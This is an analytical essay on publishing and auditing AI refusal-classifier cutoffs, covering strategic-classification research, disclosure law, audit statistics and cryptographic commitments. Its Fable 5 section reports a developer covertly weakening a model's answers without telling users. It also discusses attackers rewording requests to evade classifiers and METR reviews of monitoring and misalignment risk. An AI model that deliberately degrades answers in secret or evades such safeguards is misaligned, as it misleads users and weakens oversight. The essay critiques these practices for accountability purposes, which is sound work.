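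The bank estimates how far people can shift their scores and moves the cutoff by that amount, as a safety margin. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam in a Brazilian social network, where a spammer can't remove a link to harmful software without defeating the purpose of the message. Their classifier did better than a standard one even when they had misjudged how hard it was for spammers to change their messages and there was only a little gaming. They also proved that, under some assumptions about how hard such changes are, finding even a nearly optimal rule is computationally intractable. They call secrecy "not a robust solution", since rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from decisions, but they accept that it may be necessary in some cases.

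Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) asked in *Strategic Classification in the Dark* what happens if the bank keeps its cutoff of 80 but hides it. Applicants then have to infer the rule from other people's results. Suppose they all conclude that the cutoff is 75. An applicant at 65 pays for 10 points, reaches 75 and is rejected. An applicant at 77 sees no need to change anything and is also rejected. Because of the five-point error, every qualified applicant below 80 is denied a loan.

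"Strategic Classification in the Dark" defines the price of opacity as the error rate with a hidden rule minus the error rate with a public one, and proves a condition under which it must be positive. In the paper's model, hiding the rule only turns acceptances into rejections. Suppose the public rule is wrong about 5 percent of people and hiding it changes the result for 12 percent. At most 5 of those 12 percentage points can be corrections, so at least 7 must be new mistakes, and the error rate rises by at least 2 points. In general, secrecy increases the error rate whenever it changes the result for more than twice the share of people that the public rule gets wrong.

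Ghalme and colleagues also ran simulations on 20,222 loan records from the lending site Prosper. When applicants had seen few examples, hiding the rule raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points. With 4,096 examples each, it still added about 4 points. Applicants with few contacts on the site suffered most, because they had less to learn from. But the paper also includes cases in which the bank does better by keeping its rule secret.

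A later paper, *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025), considers rules that change over time, as refusal classifiers do. It assumes that people who can't see the current rule respond to a weighted average of past ones. In one result, hiding the rule raises the upper bound on the decision-maker's mistakes by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), where γ measures how much weight people give to old rules. If γ is 0.9, the bound is ten times as high. Because this is an upper bound, hiding the rule could do less damage in practice.

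### Where AI refusals differ from loans

These results weaken the case for secrecy, but several of their assumptions fail for AI refusals.

| Assumption in the loan models | AI refusals |
|---|---|
| Changing one's details has a known cost | Rewording a request costs almost nothing, but the answer must still be useful |
| Everyone tries to pass | Most users just ask their question, and a few attackers try hard |
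| The two kinds of error count equally | One missed harm may be as bad as thousands of false refusals |
| Each person gets one decision | A user can ask again within seconds |

The most important factor is how much worse one kind of error is than the other. Suppose hiding a rule turns 1,000 answers into refusals, of which 990 were harmless and 10 harmful. The number of errors rises by 980, so Ghalme and colleagues' measure would favour publication. A custodian board that accepts up to 2,000 false refusals to prevent one missed harm would favour secrecy, because it would accept up to 20,000 to prevent 10. The theory therefore gives much clearer support for publishing a rule about rude jokes than one about pathogens. Nobody seems to have measured whether hiding the cutoff number alone would stop even one harmful answer.

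Because requests are easy to reword, a guardrail that checks only requests is also easier to fool than one that checks both requests and answers. An attacker can change the question freely but still needs the dangerous content in the answer, much as the spammer needs the link.

In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, law professors Cofone and Strandburg (2019) offer a better way to decide what to hide. They argue that institutions exaggerate the danger of people "gaming the system". Disclosure causes harmful gaming only if people learn about something that they can change, find it worthwhile to change, and don't become more deserving of the result by changing. People also have to understand how the algorithm combines its inputs, which is difficult when there are many. Disclosing an obviously relevant factor adds little, because people would have guessed it.

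By these tests, AI requests are easier to game than loan applications, since a user can change wording more easily than income. But a user can't learn from the cutoff alone how a classifier combines thousands of features of a text, and can guess without a published rule that questions about nerve agents are sensitive. The case for hiding the scores and the classifier is much stronger, because they do provide usable information. Cofone and Strandburg describe the same division in lending, where banks and credit bureaus disclose which factors they consider but not the exact weights.

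Some strategic behaviour is welcome. A nurse who is refused an answer about an overdose may learn from the category rules to explain the clinical situation, and then get the answer the system should have given at first. An attacker may tell the same story, so the system can't simply accept it. Still, keeping the rules secret would hurt the nurse more, because a determined attacker has more time to experiment.

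Cofone and Strandburg also warn that institutions have their own reasons for secrecy, such as hiding poor design or avoiding accountability. A developer with an embarrassingly lax cutoff could say that publishing it would help criminals, and an outsider could not easily tell whether this was the real reason. The developer should have to say which information it is withholding and how an attacker could use it. It could explain the attack confidentially to a regulator or custodian board if a public explanation would be dangerous.

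## What to publish and how outsiders can check it

Suppose a developer announces that its system blocks any biology request with a harm estimate of 0.01 or more. This amounts to a promise to answer only when the chance of harm is below 1 percent, but only if the estimates are calibrated, meaning that about 1 percent of the requests given a 1 percent chance of being harmful really are harmful.

### What the number tells an auditor

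An auditor can test calibration by collecting requests with similar scores and asking experts to label them. If 10,000 requests score about 0.01 and the experts find 100 harmful ones, the scores are calibrated at that level. If they find 500, the rate of harmful requests near the cutoff is five times the published figure.

Classifier scores can badly overstate the chance that a request is harmful, because developers often train on collections with a far larger share of harmful examples than real traffic has. If a classifier is perfectly calibrated on a collection where half the examples are harmful, a score of 0.99 there means odds of 99 to 1 that an example is harmful. In real traffic, where perhaps 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, the starting odds are 1 to 9,999 instead of 1 to 1. The same evidence then gives odds of 99 to 9,999, or a probability of about 1 percent. A cutoff of 0.99 would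 therefore block some requests that have only about a 1 percent chance of being harmful, even though it looks far too permissive.

Calibration alone doesn't make a guardrail useful. A system that gave every request in that traffic an estimate of 1 in 10,000 would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't distinguish a poisoner's request from a chemistry teacher's. So the auditor also needs the rates of false refusals and missed harms, and the definition of harm the experts used for their labels.

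Nobody can directly check calibration for catastrophes. The alpha rule in the Scientist AI design may compare probabilities as small as 1 in a million, and testing those would take many millions of comparable cases with known outcomes. An auditor can test the predictor on more common events, but has to assume that its accuracy carries over to the rare ones.

### What different readers need

A toxicologist whose question the system blocks needs to know that a limit applied, which category it belongs to and how to appeal. Knowing that the cutoff is 0.30 would not help them. Researchers who compare systems need both error rates, along with the test method and sample sizes so they can repeat the measurement.

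Error rates describe only the traffic that the classifier screens, so the developer should also publish the share of all traffic that it screens. Without that figure, outsiders could not notice a gap like the one The Next Web reported in Anthropic's screening of contractors' conversations.

Courts need the change history most. If someone sues over a poisoning in March, the judge has to know how the system was set then, who approved that setting and what error rates they had seen. A change history also helps the public notice when a company gradually weakens its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their safety frameworks without a clear justification, and warned that without change logs outsiders can't easily tell this from legitimate adaptation.

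A regulator needs all of these items and the cutoff itself, because it may have to order a change. Everyone else would mainly use the cutoff to notice when it changes and ask questions.

### The hidden limit in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a restriction that users could not see. It applied to requests about developing the most advanced language models, such as how to build the systems that train them or design specialised chips. Anthropic disclosed this only in a passage of the 319-page system card, where it originally wrote that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user", as quoted by the software developer and blogger Willison (2026).

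Anthropic would weaken Fable 5's answer to such a request, for example by altering the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activity or retraining a small part of the model. Fable 5 would not refuse the request or pass it to another model. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other developers build powerful systems that might lack adequate safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that enforcing this by technical means would avoid speeding up those most willing to break the terms.

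Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. The affected share of those organisations' own traffic could be much higher. If they sent an average amount of traffic and accounted for all the affected requests, Anthropic would have weakened at least 30 percent of the answers they received (0.03 / 0.1). They were probably heavier users than average, which would lower that share, but some research teams could still have lost much of the model's value without knowing it.

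Anthropic's covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5 drew a backlash within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that critics included AI safety experts who usually side with the company. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for the same kind of research. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that critics also feared academics would no longer be able to measure the model's abilities.

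Anthropic reversed the policy the day after the launch and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and developers using the API would receive a reason for each refusal. In a second post, Willison (2026) quoted the company's explanation that it had originally chosen an invisible safeguard because people can probe a visible one, which therefore has to be robust and takes longer to build. The invisible safeguard could be narrower, so Anthropic was able to launch quickly with very few false positives. The company told Goldman that users might see more false positives as it refined the new classifiers.

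This explanation has some merit, because an attacker who gets no signal of failure learns less from each attempt. That is also the best reason for hiding a classifier's scores. But hiding the fact that an answer has been limited does much more damage than hiding a score or cutoff. After an open refusal, users can appeal, rephrase the question or try another company's model, even if the cutoff is secret. If they receive a deliberately weakened answer instead, they may mistake it for the model's best work and abandon a good idea because the suggested experiment failed.

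Hidden limits also deprive the developer of evidence. People don't complain about restrictions they can't detect, so Anthropic would have had to rely largely on its own checks to find false positives. Every researcher who got a poor answer would also have had reason to suspect sabotage.

Anthropic disclosed the policy in general terms, which let critics force a change within about a day. But it did not notify users in each individual case, and they need that notice to act. A developer that wants to frustrate an attacker can refuse openly. A deliberately bad answer can hurt someone who asked in good faith, especially if the question is about a drug dose or a safety valve.

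The episode also shows why a change history should preserve the old text. The 11 June changelog entry in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records that the company changed these safeguards and rewrote their description. The new description omits the original wording and the estimate of affected traffic, so readers have to find an older copy elsewhere to see what Anthropic first announced.

### What the law requires

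California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice all rely on safety frameworks, the documents in which companies explain how they manage catastrophic risks. SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. Signing the EU code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the AI Act.

| Rules | What the public gets | What officials get | What companies may withhold |
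|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The framework, any material change within 30 days with a justification, and a report on each new model | Summaries of risks from models used inside the company, and reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | From public documents: trade secrets and details that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
| RAISE Act | Similar documents | Incident reports within 72 hours | Similar details |
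| EU code | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risks | The full framework and model reports | From the public: details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information. From officials: only what national-security law protects |

None of these rules requires a developer to publish the cutoff for a refusal classifier. SB 53 does require large developers to describe their safeguards and the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities. A company could meet that requirement with a general description of its classifiers, then change a cutoff without changing the framework.

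California's redaction rule is still a useful model. A company that redacts a document has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. Readers know that something is missing, and an investigator can ask for it later. Under the EU's rules, officials get more complete documents, but the public is entitled to less.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That might cover a developer's announcement that its threshold had not changed, if the developer had replaced its biology classifier with a more lenient one. A court would have to decide whether the announcement was misleading even though it was literally true.

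### Measuring refusals from outside

Outsiders can measure false refusals without the developer's help by sending harmless questions and counting how many the system blocks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collected results from independent testers who tried Fable 5 before its withdrawal in June.

| Tester or test | Material | Refusals or fallbacks |
|---|---|---|
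| Artificial Analysis | Ten tests of economically useful tasks | About 8 percent |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks that the model carries out alone | About 35 percent |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100 percent |

These results don't contradict Anthropic's figure of under 5 percent of sessions, because they come from a different mix of requests. A developer that publishes an average should therefore break it down by subject.

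The way refusals are counted can greatly change a benchmark score. Vals AI tested Fable 5 with the fallback to Opus enabled, then recalculated the scores with every refusal counted as a failure. The overall score fell only from 75.14 to 74.92 percent, but the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18 to 55.56 percent. Anthropic's classifiers must therefore have blocked at least 37 percent of the GPQA Diamond questions, and probably more, since Opus would have answered some of the blocked ones incorrectly. These are exam questions, so most of the blocks were presumably false refusals.

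Some of Anthropic's choices made this work harder. Its programming tool, Claude Code, recorded a switch to Opus in a separate log entry instead of in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to see which model they had measured. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic would have kept the secret questions for 30 days. Measured refusal rates also go out of date whenever Anthropic updates the classifiers. A developer could partly solve this by attaching the classifier's version number to every refusal and fallback notice.

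Missed harms are much harder to measure from outside. A tester has to send harmful requests, which may break the developer's terms and get the account closed. Experts then have to judge the answers. Researchers who do this responsibly need legal protection and the developer's permission.

### How many tests an auditor needs

By the 3/n limit that the custodian board used, a guardrail that blocks all of 300 harmful test requests has shown only that it probably misses fewer than 1 percent. The limit comes from the chance of n clean results in a row. If the true miss rate is m and the tests are independent, that chance is

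(1 − m)ⁿ

If a system has a miss rate of 1 percent, the probability of finding no misses in 300 tests is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05. An auditor who finds none can therefore rule out a miss rate of 1 percent or more with about 95 percent confidence.

Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean tests, because 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ is also about 0.05. The difference matters for a large service. If it receives a million harmful requests a year, a miss rate of 1 percent means 10,000 harmful answers, while a rate of 1 in 10,000 means 100. Each miss during the audit raises the number of tests needed:

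| Misses found | Tests needed to show a rate below 1 percent | Tests needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 300 | About 30,000 |
| 1 | About 470 | About 47,000 |
| 2 | About 630 | About 63,000 |

The auditor has to choose the number of tests in advance. If the developer repairs the classifier after each miss and repeats the same questions until it passes, a final run with no misses proves very little. The tests must also differ from one another. If an auditor writes 300 requests and has an AI model reword each one 100 times, a classifier that recognises one version will probably recognise most of the others. The 30,000 results could provide little more evidence than the original 300 tests.

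Audits also need expert attempts to defeat the safeguards, and should report those results separately from the results on the test set.

Auditors can also check real traffic, but random sampling takes a lot of reading. In the earlier example, 100 of a million requests were harmful and the guardrail blocked half of them, so an auditor would have to read about 20,000 answered requests to expect to find one missed harm. The auditor can read fewer by sampling mainly from requests that scored just below the cutoff and correcting for the uneven sampling when calculating the miss rate. The auditor should still read some requests with very low scores, because the best-disguised harmful requests will be among them.

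### Committing to a secret cutoff

A developer can keep its cutoff secret now and prove later which number it chose by using a cryptographic commitment, which works like a dated note in a sealed envelope. The commitment uses a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a 256-bit string called a hash. The same file always produces the same hash, and nobody has publicly shown a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

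1. The developer writes a record with the cutoff, the date, the definition of harm and the hash of the classifier file.
2. It generates a random value of 256 bits.
3. It joins the random value to the record, hashes the two together and publishes the result. This hash is the commitment.
4. It keeps the record and the random value secret.
5. When an auditor or court needs to check the cutoff, the developer hands over both. The auditor hashes them again and compares the result with the published commitment.

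If the developer has changed the cutoff in the record from 0.30 to 0.25, the hashes won't match.

Without the random value, outsiders could discover the cutoff by guessing. There are only about a hundred possible cutoffs with two decimal places, so someone who knew or could guess the rest of the record could hash every version in a fraction of a second and see which one matched. With the random value, they would also have to guess one of about 10⁷⁷ possibilities. The developer needs a new random value for each commitment, since anyone who learned an old one could use it to guess the other cutoffs.

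*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) proposes commitments of this kind for automated decisions by governments and companies. It argues that publishing a system's code is often neither necessary nor sufficient for holding its owner to account. People need assurance that the owner fixed the rule beforehand and applied the same rule to everyone. A commitment shows that the rule was fixed beforehand. To show that it was applied to everyone, the paper suggests zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical technique that can confirm that a decision followed from the committed rule without revealing the rule.

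Such proofs require far more computing than the decision itself, so producing one for every answer from a large chatbot is impractical. An auditor could instead pick a few thousand past requests at random, run them through the committed classifier and check that the scores and decisions match the developer's logs. The developer must commit to the logs as well as the classifier before the auditor picks the requests. Otherwise, it could alter the logs to match the classifier's results.

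A dishonest developer could also publish commitments to ten different cutoffs and later reveal whichever looked best. To prevent this, an independent body should keep a public, numbered list with only one valid commitment for each category at any time. Even then, a commitment proves only which cutoff the developer chose, and a developer could choose a reckless one and keep to it.

### Confidential audits and their redactions

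An auditor with confidential access can judge whether the cutoff is any good. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent audits of the leading AI companies, with secure access to non-public information. It argues that publication alone can't create justified trust, because many details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Auditors might read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

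The proposal defines four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to reach the second level soon, where auditors have more access and rely less on the company's statements. They consider the top two levels infeasible for now, and an auditor could rule out significant deception only at the fourth. An auditor today might therefore not detect a developer that presented one classifier for inspection and used another to decide which answers to withhold. Commitments and random checks of the logs would make that deception harder.

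Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. This suits refusal classifiers, which a developer may retrain every few weeks, because an audit of June's classifier should not reassure anyone about August's. To protect auditors' independence, the paper recommends that auditors disclose financial ties, that companies be unable to shop for a lenient auditor, and that staff wait before moving between auditors and companies. The public might get a redacted report, while the company's board and sometimes a regulator get the full one.

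The nonprofit METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, has already done this kind of work, and its reviews of Anthropic show how much redactions matter. In March, METR (2026) reviewed the unredacted text of the company's report on sabotage risks and discussed what Anthropic had removed from the public version. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of four companies, stated that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions.

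In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misaligned behaviour. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, partly because of examples that appeared only in the private version of its report, so readers could not check them. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the October review but removed nothing. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could assess its reasoning better than its facts.

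METR had much deeper access for its November study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent over eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. But readers could check less of the result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Bot Mutiny adds that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

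METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early warning threshold by July. The public version of Anthropic's report put the speed-up below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. The public statement was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was to 2. The same could easily happen with a refusal classifier. A developer that promises a miss rate below 1 percent should publish the estimate and its margin of error, because "below 1 percent" could mean 0.1 percent or 0.99 percent.

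In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that society can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. She also thinks talk of auditing is premature, since AI companies rarely make structured, verifiable claims about the risk of losing control of AI. Her objection applies less to refusals, because a miss rate on a fixed test set is a structured claim that outsiders could verify. It does apply to vague assurances, such as the one Anthropic gave about its August biology update.

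Anthropic's reason for the November redactions would rarely justify hiding error rates. Details of a training method might help a rival build a stronger model, but learning that Anthropic's biology classifier misses 2 percent of harmful requests would not. A developer might have a security reason to delay publishing a sudden rise in misses until it has fixed the fault, but it should report the rise to a regulator immediately.

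### A disclosure schedule

The schedule below would give each group the information it can use. It is meant for developers whose models could help someone cause mass harm, and would be excessive for a small company that filters insults.

| Information | Who sees it | When |
|---|---|---|
| That a limit changed or blocked this answer, its category and how to appeal | The user | Every time, with the answer or refusal |
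| The existence of every limit, and the category rules | Everyone | At launch and whenever they change |
| Both error rates by subject, with sample sizes, margins of error and the share of traffic screened | Everyone | At launch, after each significant update and every three months |
| The cutoff for offensive language and similar content | Everyone | At launch and whenever it changes |
| The cutoff for pathogens, cyberattacks and similar dangers | The regulator, the auditor and any custodian board | Before it takes effect |
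| A commitment to that cutoff | Everyone | On the day it takes effect |
| The same cutoff, once retired | Everyone | Six months after the developer replaces both the cutoff and the classifier |
| A summary of each change, with reasons | Everyone | Before a loosening, and within three days of an emergency tightening |
| The full change log, including who requested and approved each change | The regulator, the auditor, any custodian board, and courts on request | Continuously, with records kept for at least five years |
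| The classifier, individual scores and secret test questions | Vetted auditors, on secure premises | Before launch and after each significant update |
| A serious new bypass | The regulator | Within a day, with a public summary once the developer has fixed it |

The cutoffs for dangerous subjects stay secret while they are in use because even a small benefit to an attacker could outweigh what the public would gain from knowing the number. If tests showed that publication made no difference to attackers, the developer should publish those cutoffs too. In either case, it should always tell users when a limit has affected their answer.

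Any redaction in a public document should be labelled with the reason for it and the names of the outside bodies that have seen the missing text. The auditor, not the developer, should decide whether the missing text was important to the conclusions, and should be free to publish that judgement. The developer could ask for a delay of up to 30 days to fix a dangerous flaw, but should not be able to veto the finding that its guardrail failed.
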